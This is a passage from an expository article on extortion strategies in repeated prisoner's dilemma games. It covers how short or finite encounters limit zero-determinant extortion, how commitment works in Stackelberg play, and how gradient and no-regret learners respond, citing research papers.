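With the standard payoffs, the mildest extortion at a given w is similar but slightly less regular. For χ = 3 and w = 9/13, X plays (1, 0, 7/9, 0). Against a target that always cooperates, X defects for a round or so and then cooperates until the end. Copying the target's last move exactly wouldn't work here, because the effect of X's move on the account depends on the target's move in the same round. Dimou and McAvoy illustrate the difference by playing blends of tit-for-tat and constant defection against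 10,000 random opponents. The payoffs fall on straight lines in a donation game, but generally form two-dimensional regions with the standard payoffs.

The ratios that remain possible in short games also give the target little reason to comply. At w = 0.6 and χ = 6, a target that always cooperates gains half a point per round over one that always defects, or 1.25 points over an average encounter. To get this, the target has to accept a payoff of 0 in the first round, and 40% of encounters end after that round. Full compliance would give the extortioner an average of 4 per round, but it earns more than the 3 it could have had from mutual cooperation only if the target's payoff rises more than two-thirds of the way from always defecting to always cooperating.

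A target that cooperates only once, then goes back to defecting, gains even less. At χ = 3 and the minimum w, it gains 15/13 points on average, as it did in the endless game. At χ = 10, the chance that another round follows and X cooperates in it is only 14/41, and the average gain falls to 0.37 points. About two out of three such trials therefore fail, and a target that learns from only a few of them could easily conclude that cooperating doesn't raise its score.

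### The same condition as for reciprocity

The first term in Ichinose and Masuda's condition, (T − R)/(T − P), is the lowest probability of another round, w, at which permanent retaliation deters defection. Tit-for-tat needs w to be at least this high to deter a player from always defecting.

Equalizers show why this is not a coincidence. If Y defects while X cooperates, a retaliator must be able to take back at least Y's immediate gain in later rounds. An equalizer must take back exactly that gain, so it needs the same power to punish, and both need w ≥ 1/2. The second term, (P − S)/(R − S), comes from the case where X defects and Y cooperates. Y then loses P − S = 1, and an equalizer, unlike a retaliator, must be able to compensate Y for that loss in later rounds. The most extreme extortion is so close to an equalizer that both terms apply to it too.

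Any relationship long enough for exact extortion is therefore also long enough for reciprocity to support cooperation, so an extortioner chooses an unequal arrangement when an equal one is available. Some relationships long enough for cooperation are too short for exact extortion. If T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, retaliation can sustain cooperation once w reaches 1/3, or 1.5 expected rounds, but forcing an exact extortionate ratio requires w above 1/2.

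### A longer memory doesn't help

All the strategies so far remember a single round. Software agents can often consult the full record of an encounter, but Dimou and McAvoy prove that a more sophisticated strategy doesn't lower the w needed for extortion. If a strategy of any complexity can force a payoff relation at some w, a much simpler one can force it at the same w.

Dimou and McAvoy's method builds on McAvoy and Hauert's and is a general form of the running account. In each round, the outcome departs from the target relation by some amount, and the player corrects for this through its choice of next move. Dimou and McAvoy call this "next-round correction". McAvoy and Hauert had shown that a memory-one strategy forces the relation if it always makes the right correction. Dimou and McAvoy widened the class of strategies slightly so that the converse also holds, and any strategy in the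 wider class that forces the relation must make such corrections.

The proof that memory adds nothing then goes roughly as follows. It starts with a strategy that has an arbitrarily long memory and forces some relation. At every point in the encounter, the remaining rounds must make up some balance in expectation. This balance is bounded, because the remaining rounds can only make up so much. Dimou and McAvoy look at how the strategy plays at the points where the balance comes closest to its highest and lowest possible values. They show that a player can correct every balance in between by mixing these two responses in proportions that depend on the last round. The player has to remember only Y's last move and the probabilities it used for its own last move.

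In the prisoner's dilemma, for any χ above 1, the two responses are cooperation and defection, and the table gives the minimum w. An agent that reads the entire transcript therefore needs the same minimum w as one that remembers a single round. The result covers only relations that hold exactly, on average, against every opponent. It does not cover how much X can take from particular opponents when w is lower.

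In other games, the best pair of responses may involve randomizing. Dimou and McAvoy give an example with two actions per player in which switching between the two pure actions requires w ≥ 3/4. If the player switches instead between one pure action and an even mixture of both, w ≥ 2/3 is enough. They show that finding the best pair is a linear programming problem, which means maximizing a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Computers can solve such problems efficiently. For any two-player game with a finite number of actions, a computer can determine whether a player can force a given relation, find the smallest w at which this is possible, and produce a strategy that does it. Dimou and McAvoy also prove that if X can force a relation at some w, X can force it at any higher w, including in the endless game.

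A target can be extorted even if it has more options than the extortioner. In McAvoy and Hauert's continuous donation game, each player can give any amount from nothing up to a maximum. They show that X can extort by giving only the maximum or nothing, even though Y can choose any amount in between. The threshold is the same as in the ordinary donation game, with b and c as the benefit and cost of a maximum gift. They ran extortioners with factors of 2 and 3 at w = 0.95 against 1,000 random opponents each, and the payoffs fell on the predicted lines. X does need to know how to respond to every amount Y might give, not only to the two extremes.

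### Exactly equal payoffs need a game without end

At χ = 1 the formula gives a minimum w of 1, so no strategy can force equal payoffs if there is any chance that the game will end. Even tit-for-tat, which forces them in the endless game, no longer does.

The first move alone prevents X from guaranteeing equal payoffs against every opponent. If Y always defects, X must never cooperate, because each time it does, it falls 5 points behind and can't catch up. If Y always cooperates, X must never defect, because each time it does, it gets 5 points ahead and mutual cooperation never closes the gap. X has to choose its first move before it knows which opponent it faces, so either choice is wrong against one of them. An extortioner avoids this problem because mutual cooperation gives it less than the share it demands, so those rounds can offset the lead from its opening defection.

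Dimou and McAvoy prove a more general version. In a symmetric game that ends, a player can force equal payoffs only with a fixed way of playing that ignores the opponent, which would also work in a single round. The prisoner's dilemma has no such way of playing, so a player can force equal payoffs in it only if the game has no end.

In practice, tit-for-tat comes close to matching its opponent's score. It never finishes an encounter more than 5 points behind, so its average score per round is at most 5(1 − w) below its opponent's. Against a player who always defects, the gap is 1 point per round at w = 0.8 (0.8 against 1.8), but only 0.05 at w = 0.99.

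Dimou and McAvoy show that in asymmetric games, unlike symmetric ones, a player can sometimes force equal payoffs even if the game ends. Suppose cooperating costs each player 1 point, but X's cooperation is worth 5 to Y and Y's is worth only 3 to X. Because X's help is worth more, X's move changes the gap between their payoffs by 6 points and Y's by only 4. X can therefore offset whatever Y does if w is at least 4/6, which means an expected length of at least three rounds. Y cannot do the same, because its moves change the gap too little.

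Even in an endless game, zero-determinant strategies can't always equalize the players' payoffs. In *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma*, Nakamura and Ueda (2026) study a game in which two sets of payoff values alternate from round to round and form a prisoner's dilemma only on average. They prove that tit-for-tat doesn't always equalize the players' payoffs in this game, and that for some payoff values no zero-determinant strategy does.

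## What can still be extracted when exact extortion is impossible?

An agent is not necessarily safe from extortion when w is 1/2 or less, even though no strategy can then force an exact extortionate ratio. An extortioner, X, only has to succeed against its one target, not every possible opponent. X profits if the target does better by giving in than by always defecting, and if giving in leaves the target with the smaller share. X can arrange this at any w above 1/5, and also when both players know which round is last, although exact enforcement is impossible in that case however long the encounter is.

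### Taking turns, with the extortioner first

Suppose w = 0.4, so that an encounter lasts 1.67 rounds on average. X defects in the first round and afterwards cooperates only if, in the previous round, it defected and Y cooperated (p0 = 0 and (0, 0, 1, 0) in the notation for memory-one strategies). X therefore responds to each such concession by cooperating once, in the next round, if there is one.

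Y's best reply is to alternate, starting with cooperation. When X is about to cooperate, Y should defect, because this earns 5 instead of 3 and X will defect in the following round either way. When X is about to defect, Y gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. But if Y cooperates and there is another round, which has a 40% chance, it can earn 5 instead of 1 in that round. Cooperating therefore gains Y an average of 0.4 × 4 − 1 = 0.6 points.

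X then gets 5 in every odd round and Y gets 5 in every even round. The odd rounds have a combined weight of 1/(1 + w) and the even rounds w/(1 + w). X therefore averages 5/1.4 = 3.57 and Y averages 2/1.4 = 1.43, which makes X's surplus six times Y's. No strategy can force a ratio of exactly six unless w is at least 0.6.

| w | Expected rounds | X's average | Y's average | Ratio of surpluses | Y's expected gain from one concession |
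|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 3.85 | 1.15 | 18.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 3.57 | 1.43 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.13 | 1.88 | 2.43 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2.78 | 2.22 | 1.45 | 2.2 |

The last column is 4w − 1, so the rule gives Y a reason to concede whenever w is above 1/4.

These ratios hold only if the target gives its best reply. If Y cooperates in every round at w = 0.4, X averages 4.43 and Y averages 0.86, which is less than Y would get by always defecting. Under exact extortion, full cooperation would be Y's best reply.

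The two players are just taking turns, and X's advantage comes from going first, because its turn always happens while Y's happens only if the encounter continues. The advantage almost disappears in long encounters, and once w is above 2/3, X earns less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

X may not need much commitment to keep its side of this arrangement. When its turn comes to cooperate, it gives up 1 point for a chance w of earning 5 instead of 1 in the next round, the same exchange Y faced. If Y would stop conceding after a missed repayment, X has a reason to repay whenever w is above 1/4. X does have to commit to never conceding first, but Y could make the same commitment, and then both would get 1. When w is between 1/4 and 1/2, taking turns can therefore be stable even though permanent retaliation can't sustain steady mutual cooperation.

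### No incentive at one-fifth or below

X can still extract when w is slightly below 1/4 by offering a larger reward. Suppose X defects until Y cooperates once, and then always cooperates, whatever Y does. If Y concedes, it does best to cooperate in the first round and defect afterwards. Y then averages 5w and X averages 5(1 − w), so Y does better by conceding than by always defecting if w is above 1/5. At w = 0.22, Y gets 1.10 and X gets 3.90.

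No strategy can do this at a lower w. In any round, Y scores at least 1 point less by cooperating than by defecting (1 less if X defects, 2 less if X cooperates), and only later rounds can make up the loss. Y can guarantee itself at least 1 point in each later round by defecting, and it can never get more than 5, so cooperating now can raise its score in each later round by at most 4. The expected number of later rounds is w/(1 − w), so the total future gain is at most 4w/(1 − w), which exceeds 1 only if w is above 1/5. This holds however much X remembers and whether or not it randomizes.

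This floor protects a target that maximizes its own payoff and knows w. Suppose w is 0.2 but Y believes it is 0.4. Against the turn-taking rule, Y expects to gain 0.6 points from each concession but loses 0.2. It averages 0.83 points and X averages 4.17. A target that cooperates unconditionally does even worse, since a plain defector scores 5 points against it in every round, even if the encounter lasts only one.

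### When both players know the last round

Now suppose the encounter lasts exactly N rounds and both players know it. X wants three times Y's surplus and keeps the same running account as before, which changes by −4 after CC, −13 after CD, 7 after DC and 0 after DD.

In the last round, Y can change the account's final balance and X can't respond. Y's choice between cooperation and defection changes the balance by 7 points if X defects and by 9 if X cooperates. So no strategy can make the account end at zero against every opponent, however large N is. The same is true of any other extortionate ratio.

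X can still get very close with the three-to-one strategy for endless play, which opens with defection and then uses (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0). In the proof by addition, the change in X's probability of cooperating after each outcome was 1/13 of the corresponding entry in the account. Adding up these changes over N rounds gives X's probability of cooperating in round N + 1, had there been one, minus its probability in round 1, which is zero. Therefore

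X's total surplus − 3 × Y's total surplus = 13 × c_(N+1),

where the totals are expected values and c_(N+1) is the probability that X would cooperate in round N + 1.

The right-hand side can't be negative, so X always gets at least three times Y's surplus. The right-hand side is zero if Y defects in the last round, because X never cooperates after Y has defected. A self-interested target will defect in the last round because it has no future cooperation to lose. X therefore gets exactly three times the surplus of the targets most likely to give in for their own benefit, and more than three times the surplus of a target that cooperates to the end.

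The shortest case is N = 2. In the first round Y cooperates and gets 0, while X gets 5. In the second round Y defects and X cooperates with probability 7/13, so Y expects 5 × 7/13 + 1 × 6/13 = 41/13 and X expects 6/13. Over the two rounds Y totals 41/13, about 3.15, and X totals 71/13, about 5.46. Relative to the 2 that Y would get by always defecting, Y's surplus is 15/13 and X's is 45/13. If Y cooperates in both rounds, Y totals only 1.62 and X totals 8.92.

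In the earlier example of a ten-delivery contract, Y's best reply to this strategy is to cooperate on the first nine deliveries and defect on the tenth. Y then totals about 18.5 points, compared with 10 if it always defects. X totals about 35.4, compared with the 30 it would get if both cooperated throughout.

### Why backward induction still matters

These calculations assume that X keeps to its strategy. In the two-round case, that strategy requires X to cooperate with probability 7/13 in the last round, which can only lower its payoff. If X is free to change its mind, it will defect instead. If Y foresees this, it knows that conceding in the first round loses it 1 point with no later repayment, so it defects too and each player scores 2 in total. In a longer encounter, backward induction rules out every earlier repayment and concession in the same way.

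X's threat to defect against a target that refuses to cooperate is still credible under this reasoning, because defecting is in X's interest anyway. Its promise to repay a concession is not credible, so an extortioner in an encounter of known length needs commitment mainly to make its rewards believable.

*Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2022) works out how much a player can gain from such a commitment. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy and announces it, and the follower chooses a best reply. Here the leader commits to a program for all N rounds and can do much better than by defecting in every round, even though the follower knows when play will end.

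One of their programs for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates until the follower defects, and then defects for good. The follower's best reply is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, so over ten rounds the leader totals 27 and the follower 32. Commitment helps both players, but it helps the follower more. Another program defects for the first half of the encounter and cooperates for the second half, but if the follower ever defects, the leader defects from then on. The follower's best reply is the same, and over ten rounds the leader totals 37 and the follower 17, which is still 7 more than the follower would get by always defecting.

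The leader can demand only so much one-sided cooperation. If it demanded this in nine rounds out of ten, the follower would refuse, because complying would earn it at most 5 points. Collina and colleagues find the limit by maximizing the leader's average payoff subject to the follower averaging at least 1. The maximum is 13/3, or about 4.33 a round, and no committed leader can exceed it at any N. X's payoff in the endless game approaches the same value as the extortion factor grows.

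They also give a general recipe for approaching this limit, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The recipe puts the follower's worst rounds first and its best rounds last, so that the follower always has more to gain by continuing. In an eleven-round game, the leader defects against a cooperating follower for six rounds, both cooperate for three, and the leader cooperates while the follower defects for the last two. The leader totals 39 and the follower 19. The recipe is only approximately optimal, and here the leader could demand more. If it defected against a cooperating follower for seven rounds, followed by three rounds of mutual cooperation and one in which only the follower defected, the leader would total 44 and the follower 14, compared with 11 for always defecting.

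But the follower has to know the program. In the eleven-round version, it gets nothing for the first six rounds, so a target learning by trial would see no benefit from cooperating during that time, and a single defection cancels every later reward. The three-to-one strategy extracts less, but it often rewards a concession in the very next round, so a target can notice the connection. Even a target that can read the program may not be able to work out its best reply. Collina and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known or expected, but it is easy for the programs their recipe produces.

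### Control with a bounded total error

The N-round result above is an instance of a general theorem. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) proves that a zero-determinant strategy keeps the expected total error within a fixed bound, whatever the opponent does and however many rounds they play.

Earlier results on endless play described what these strategies do to the players' long-run averages, and so assumed that the averages converge. Ueda aimed to remove that assumption, because the averages can fail to converge. In Ueda's example, an opponent of tit-for-tat alternates between blocks of cooperation and blocks of defection, each three times as long as the one before. The frequencies of the outcomes never converge, but the difference between the two players' expected totals stays within the bound. The theorem is therefore stronger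 than the usual statement about averages, and it applies directly to an encounter of known length.

To check the bound, Ueda simulated the equalizer (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3), which holds Y's average at 2, against an opponent that moved at random after an opening round of mutual cooperation. Averaged over a million runs, Y's total stayed within 3 points of 2 per round, as predicted. Ueda regards strategies with a smaller bound as more powerful and leaves open how to find them in general. For extortion with the standard payoffs, the memory-one formula gives a bound of at least 4χ + 1, so harsher extortion is enforced more loosely. At χ = 10 the bound is at least 41 points, which is large for a ten-round encounter.

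The bound applies to expected totals. Because X randomizes, the actual totals in a single encounter can be further from the intended ratio. Tit-for-tat doesn't randomize after its opening move, so its guarantee of finishing at most 5 points behind covers the actual totals and is therefore stronger. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, show that in any symmetric game with two actions, no opponent can finish ahead of tit-for-tat by more than the largest payoff gap in one round, even if the opponent knows what tit-for-tat will do. To exploit tit-for-tat a second time, the opponent must first cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, which erases the lead. With three or more actions the guarantee can fail, because in some games an opponent can repeat a cycle of moves that gains on tit-for-tat each time.

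An extortioner that remembers more than one round can also control the actual total payoffs. *Feedback autocratic strategies in stochastic games* (Ueda, 2026) studies strategies in which a player keeps a running total of the quantity it wants to control, and chooses one action when the total is positive and another when it is zero or negative. For three-to-one extortion, X cooperates when the running total is positive and defects otherwise. Defecting changes the total by 0 or 7, and cooperating changes it by −4 or −13, so the total always stays between −12 and 7.

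Against a target that always cooperates, this rule produces an eleven-round cycle in which X defects four times and cooperates seven times. X totals 41 points and Y totals 21, exactly the payoffs that the randomizing strategy approaches in the long run. In a two-round encounter, however, the rule fails to extort. Y cooperates, X must then cooperate, and Y defects, so both players total 5. The randomizing strategy is better for X here because it reciprocates Y's cooperation only 7 times out of 13. When there are few rounds, even a small total error can cancel the whole advantage.

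If every round has the same payoffs, feedback strategies can control only what zero-determinant strategies can. Their extra memory matters when payoffs change over time. In the alternating game that Nakamura and Ueda studied, Ueda shows that a feedback strategy can equalize the players' payoffs for some payoff values at which no memory-one zero-determinant strategy can. Dimou and McAvoy's proof that longer memory adds nothing applies to games that repeat the same payoffs, so it doesn't conflict with Ueda's result.

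### When the extortioner misjudges the horizon

An extortioner may also use the wrong strategy for the length of the encounter. In the earlier example, X played the endless three-to-one strategy at w = 0.8 against a target that always cooperated, and its surplus was 6.4 times Y's instead of three times. To find the payoffs behind that ratio, let c be the weighted share of rounds in which X cooperates. X never cooperates in the first round. In later rounds it cooperates with probability 9/13 if it did so in the previous round and 7/13 if it did not, so

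c = 0.8 × (7/13 + 2c/13),

which gives c = 0.49. X averages 5 − 2c = 4.02 and Y averages 3c = 1.47.

The excess follows from the formula for N rounds. Whenever the encounter stops, the expected account equals 13 times the probability that X would have cooperated in the next round. Here that probability averages 0.61, so X finishes about 8 points ahead of its intended share in an encounter expected to last five rounds. X would have given some of this back if the encounter had continued.

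This excess can't be negative, whatever Y does and whatever w is. The endless strategy therefore guarantees X an expected surplus at least three times Y's at every w, including values below 9/13, where no strategy can force a ratio of exactly three. Always defecting guarantees the same but gives Y no reason to cooperate. Dimou and McAvoy also obtain guarantees in the form of inequalities, but by letting a player enforce constraints that aren't linear in the payoffs, which can confine the two payoffs to a region instead of a line.

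If X uses the strategy for endless play in a game of limited length, Y has less incentive to cooperate. At w = 0.8, Y earns 0.91 points a round more by always cooperating than by always defecting if X has adjusted its strategy correctly, but only 0.47 more if X uses the endless strategy. Against the endless strategy, cooperating once and then defecting gains Y 4 × w × 7/13 − 1 points. This gain falls from 1.15 in endless play to 0.72 at w = 0.8 and reaches zero at w = 13/28, about 0.46. At or below that value, cooperating never raises Y's payoff. If Y always defects, X earns 1 point a round instead of the intended 3.73.

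The opposite error makes X too lenient. Suppose X uses the strategy adjusted for w = 0.8, (45/52, 0, 35/52, 0), when the encounter actually continues with probability 0.95. Against a target that always cooperates, X averages 3.44 and Y averages 2.35, so the ratio is only 1.8. X repays more than it needed to because it overestimated the risk that the encounter would end before it could repay.

Sometimes only the extortioner knows when play will end. In the earlier example of two agents sharing a queue of support tickets, suppose X knows that its budget runs out after thirty tickets, while Y expects the arrangement to continue and always cooperates. X can follow the strategy for endless play for 29 rounds and then defect on the last ticket. X then scores about 1.27 points more than if it had followed the strategy to the end, and Y scores about 1.91 less. X's extra gain is small compared with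 what it already takes over thirty rounds.

Whether X can force an exact ratio, end up with the larger share, or give Y a reason to cooperate therefore depends on w in different ways. At w = 0.6, no strategy can force a ratio of exactly three to one, but the endless strategy still guarantees X at least that ratio. Y's best reply is to cooperate when X is certain to defect and to defect in the next round, which gives Y 1.18 and X 3.30. At w = 0.4, the endless strategy gives Y no reason to cooperate, but taking turns still does. At w = 0.1, no strategy can make cooperation worthwhile for Y, so X can gain only if Y cooperates against its own interest or misjudges how long the encounter will last.

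## How many encounters does it take for a learner to give in?

A target that learns in small steps may need more than a hundred encounters to give in fully to three-to-one extortion. The extortioner may then need dozens more to recover what it lost while waiting. The number of encounters depends on the target's step size, the noise in its scores, the extortion ratio and the target's starting strategy. Some learners never give in, because they judge each move separately and so learn to defect.

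### Why self-interest leads towards cooperation

Mirani and McAvoy (2021) explain in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* that Press and Dyson's "evolutionary" player follows the path of steepest ascent. It keeps changing its cooperation probabilities in whichever direction raises its own payoff fastest.

Under exact extortion, each such step raises X's payoff by χ times as much as it raises Y's, and X only has to keep its strategy fixed. The introduction to Press and Dyson's Edge discussion reports that Dyson summed up the winning strategy as "go to lunch". How long X has to wait depends on how Y learns.

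### One update per encounter

Suppose Y cooperates with the same probability q in every round, whatever has happened before. X plays the three-to-one strategy with φ = 1/13, adjusted for w, and w is at least 9/13. The chance that another round follows and X cooperates in it is then 9/13 after CC, 7/13 after DC and zero otherwise. Let c be the share of rounds in which X cooperates, weighting each round by its chance of taking place. Then

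c = q × [9c + 7(1 − c)]/13, which gives c = 7q/(13 − 2q).

Y's average payoff is 1 − q + c(4 − q), or

π_Y = 1 + q(15 − 5q)/(13 − 2q).

The continuation probability drops out because X has already adjusted for it. Y's payoff keeps rising as q increases, from 1 at q = 0 to 1.91 at q = 1, but the slope falls from 1.15 to 0.62, so Y gains less from each further increase.

Suppose Y starts at q = 0 and adds η times the slope to q after each encounter, where η (eta) is the step size, or learning rate. If Y knows the slope exactly, it needs about 1.13/η encounters to reach full cooperation, which is 114 at η = 0.01. After ten encounters, q is about 0.11. Y then averages 1.13 and X averages 1.38, so the three-to-one ratio holds, but X has gained little.

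X's average payoff passes 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, when q reaches 2/3, after about 67 encounters. By then X's total is well behind what it would have earned by cooperating with a willing partner from the start, and it catches up only after about 170 encounters. If the relationship ends after 100 encounters, X would have earned more from mutual cooperation.

These counts assume that Y follows the slope of its average payoff per round. If it follows the slope of its total score per encounter instead, each step is 1/(1 − w) times as large. Y then gives in after 35 encounters instead of 114 at w = 9/13, and after a single step at w = 0.99. Longer encounters can therefore compensate for having fewer of them, but only if the learner takes larger steps when an encounter is worth more points.

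### Noise, exploration and harsher ratios

A real learner has to estimate the slope from its scores. Suppose Y has been defecting and tries cooperating once. As in the endless game, X repays with probability 7/13 and Y gains 15/13 points on average, but the standard deviation of the gain is about 2. Y needs about 12 such trials before the expected gain is twice the standard error, a common rule of thumb for telling an effect from chance. If Y gives up after three failures in a row, it has a 10% chance of abandoning cooperation before ever seeing a reward.

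For other ratios, with the largest possible φ, Y's surplus is 5q(3 − q)/[4χ + 1 − (χ − 1)q]. A larger χ flattens the slope and makes each reward less likely. The table shows how this affects the counts when w is high enough for X to enforce the ratio.

| χ | Encounters to full cooperation (η = 0.01, no noise) | Encounters before X overtakes constant mutual cooperation | Trials needed to detect the gain |
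|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 | about 160 | 5 |
| 3 | 114 | about 170 | 12 |
| 10 | 324 | about 390 | 108 |

An extortioner should therefore choose a milder ratio when it expects fewer encounters. Against this learner, χ = 3 earns more in total than χ = 10 unless the relationship lasts about 800 encounters. If the encounters are also short, however, X can exactly enforce only the harsher ratios, which this learner is slowest to accept.

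Y also has to try cooperating. If it never cooperates and learns only from what has happened, it can't discover that X rewards cooperation. A small q helps only a little. With q = 0.01 and w = 0.8, Y doesn't cooperate at all in 95% of encounters, and there is a 61% chance that it never cooperates in ten encounters.

Many learners explore by deliberately making a random move now and then. If Y tries cooperating in 5% of rounds at w = 0.8, it gets one trial every four encounters on average. The 12 trials for χ = 3 take about 48 encounters, and the 108 trials for χ = 10 take about 430. At w = 0.99, Y gets about five trials per encounter, so three encounters could be enough for χ = 3 if the trials are spaced widely enough for Y to distinguish their effects.

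A target that starts out partly cooperative gives in sooner. From q = 0.5, the noise-free learner needs about 65 encounters instead of 114. The starting point also matters for a learner with a full memory-one strategy, which has five probabilities to adjust. If it starts by always defecting, every round ends in mutual defection. The three probabilities for its moves after other outcomes then have no effect on its payoff, so learning leaves them unchanged. The slope of 15/13 is divided between the other two, with a share of 1 − w for the opening move and w for the move after mutual defection.

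### Does every route lead to cooperation?

Unlike the learner above, which adjusts only one number, a learner that adjusts five might get stuck at a strategy that no small change improves, although a better one exists. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) rules this out for games with a random end. An adapting path is a series of strategies, each with a higher payoff than the one before, that ends only when Y can improve no further. The paper proves that every such path ends with Y cooperating throughout, if X forces a positive relation and T + S lies between 2P and 2R. The standard payoffs meet the second condition, since 5 lies between 2 and 6.

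The proof uses the fact that X's and Y's payoffs rise and fall together. It shows that Y never lowers its payoff by increasing any of its four conditional probabilities of cooperating. Opening with cooperation can lower Y's payoff at first, but it raises that payoff once the four conditional probabilities have stopped rising. The theorem doesn't limit how many steps this takes.

Miyagawa and colleagues also simulated learners with a step size of 0.1. In one example with w = 0.99, the learner stopped changing after 247 updates. In another with w = 0.34, just above the threshold of 1/3 for their payoffs, it took 9,841. The starting points differed, but the main reason for the gap is probably the extortion factor, which one can work out from the strategies they used. It was about 2.4 in the first example and 133 in the second. On their scale, where mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection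 0, full cooperation earned the learner 0.49 in the first example and only 0.01 in the second. So close to the threshold, X could enforce only very high extortion factors, which gave the learner very little incentive to cooperate.

Mirani and McAvoy found that in endless games with T + S outside the required range, gradient learners often got stuck at strategies that were only locally best, even against an exact zero-determinant strategy. When X used other memory-one strategies, learners could get stuck even with payoffs inside the range. Mirani and McAvoy also found that some noise, either in the learning or in carrying out the strategy, helped learners escape. The guarantee doesn't cover an extortioner that misjudges w or plays below the exact threshold, because such a player no longer enforces an exact relation.

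### Steering a learner whose time may run out

X can make cooperation Y's best reply without enforcing an exact payoff relation. In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2025) compare how a self-interested learner responds to different fixed strategies. Against most of them, it learns to defect. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round. Against this strategy, the learner eventually cooperates, but this can be slow and X's payoff may fall along the way. Against tit-for-tat, the learner soon cooperates, and both payoffs rise together throughout.

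They argue that an exact relation is useful when X doesn't know how long the learning will last, because the relation holds whenever the learning stops. For an extortioner, this guarantees the ratio at every stage, as in the example where X had three times Y's surplus after ten encounters, but the surplus may still be small when the learning stops.

Their main result concerns stochastic games, in which the payoffs can change from round to round with the state of the environment. They give a condition under which X can enforce a linear relation in such a game, and an algorithm that lets X learn a suitable strategy from experience. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with the standard payoffs and w = 0.99, they set the algorithm to aim for equal payoffs and ran it against 100 random opponents in turn. It learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. They tested only equal or generous outcomes, but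 the condition covers any linear relation, including extortion.

In another experiment, rounds with payoffs were separated by rounds in which nobody earned anything. The opponent was a policy-gradient learner, which shifts its probabilities towards moves that led to higher rewards. Over 100 runs, payoffs rose on average, but some learners made little progress. In one such run, X's strategy had aligned the two players' interests after 100 encounters, but the learner had still not learned to cooperate. McAvoy and colleagues attribute this to the learner's method. An extortioner could face the same problem, because even with the right incentives, its target may not respond in time.

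### Learners that judge each move separately

Learning agents for auctions and automated trading often use a different method, which aims to minimize regret. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, against the same moves by the other player. An agent is a no-regret learner if its average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

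If the actions are C and D, nobody can extort a regret-minimizing learner for long. With X's moves held fixed, the learner would have earned 1 or 2 points more by defecting in each round in which it cooperated, so the expected number of such rounds can't exceed its regret. X may reward cooperation in the next round, but that reward doesn't count in favor of cooperating, because the comparison holds X's moves fixed. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) write in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* that regret-minimizing agents have no "theory of mind", and show that an agent with a dominant action learns to play it whatever the other agent does.

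The number of rounds limits how much X can get in the meantime. Each time the learner cooperates, X gains at most 4 points over mutual defection, so X's expected total over N rounds is at most N plus four times the regret. Multiplicative weights, a common algorithm, shifts probability towards actions with higher total payoffs. With the standard payoffs, it can keep its regret below about 2.9√N, so X's expected average per round is at most 2.18 over 100 rounds and 1.12 over 10,000.

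X can collect some of this without extorting. Suppose the learner starts with even odds of cooperating and has a fixed learning rate of 0.1. If X always defects, the learner cooperates about seven times before it almost stops cooperating, which brings X about 29 extra points. X collects more from a slower learner. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, describe a similar effect in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A strategist can profit while the learner is still abandoning its poor actions, and this profit is inversely proportional to the learning rate.

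*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that, under mild assumptions, a strategist facing any no-regret learner can earn an average per round as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value V, given enough rounds. V is the most the strategist could earn as the leader in a one-round Stackelberg game. If the learner has only two actions, the strategist can't do better than V in the long run. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, V is 1, the payoff for mutual defection, because the other player's best reply is always to defect.

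The result is different if the learner chooses a policy for a whole encounter instead of a single move. Each encounter then counts as one turn in a larger game, in which X can commit to extortion. Suppose that at the start of each encounter the learner chooses between always cooperating and always defecting, and X uses the exact three-to-one strategy. Cooperating earns the learner 1.91 a round and defecting 1, so minimizing regret leads it to cooperate.

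A multiplicative weights learner tuned for ten encounters would choose to cooperate in 64% of them on average, and X would average 2.75. If the learner was tuned for a hundred encounters, these figures would be 84% and 3.29. It gives in much faster than the gradient learner, partly because it starts with even odds and partly because it sees what both policies would have earned in every encounter. If it saw only the score of the policy it chose, it would need more encounters.

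Deng and colleagues show that a strategist can get more than V in some games where the learner has at least three actions and is mean-based, meaning that it rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Multiplicative weights is one example of a mean-based algorithm. The strategist can first make an action pay well for the learner, then exploit the learner while those old payoffs still count in the action's favour. Learners can protect themselves by minimizing swap regret, which is measured separately for each action over the rounds in which they used it. Against these learners, the strategist can't get more than V in the long run.

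*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) raised the question of whether there is an efficient method for finding the best way to steer a mean-based learner. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that there is none in general, unless P = NP, even if the strategist knows the learner's exact rule and accepts a small fixed loss per round. However, their proof uses games in which the number of actions grows with the number of rounds, so it doesn't rule out an efficient method for a game as small as the prisoner's dilemma.

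The guarantee that Deng and colleagues proved for one learner doesn't carry over to a group. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which a strategist facing two no-regret learners earns less than the Stackelberg value.

### When both sides learn

If X is learning too, Y has no fixed strategy to adapt to. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studies this case in an endless donation game with benefit b and cost c. The learners respond only to the other player's last move. A player's reciprocity is how much more likely that player is to cooperate after the other cooperates than after the other defects. Cooperating more raises a learner's payoff only if the other player's reciprocity exceeds c/b.

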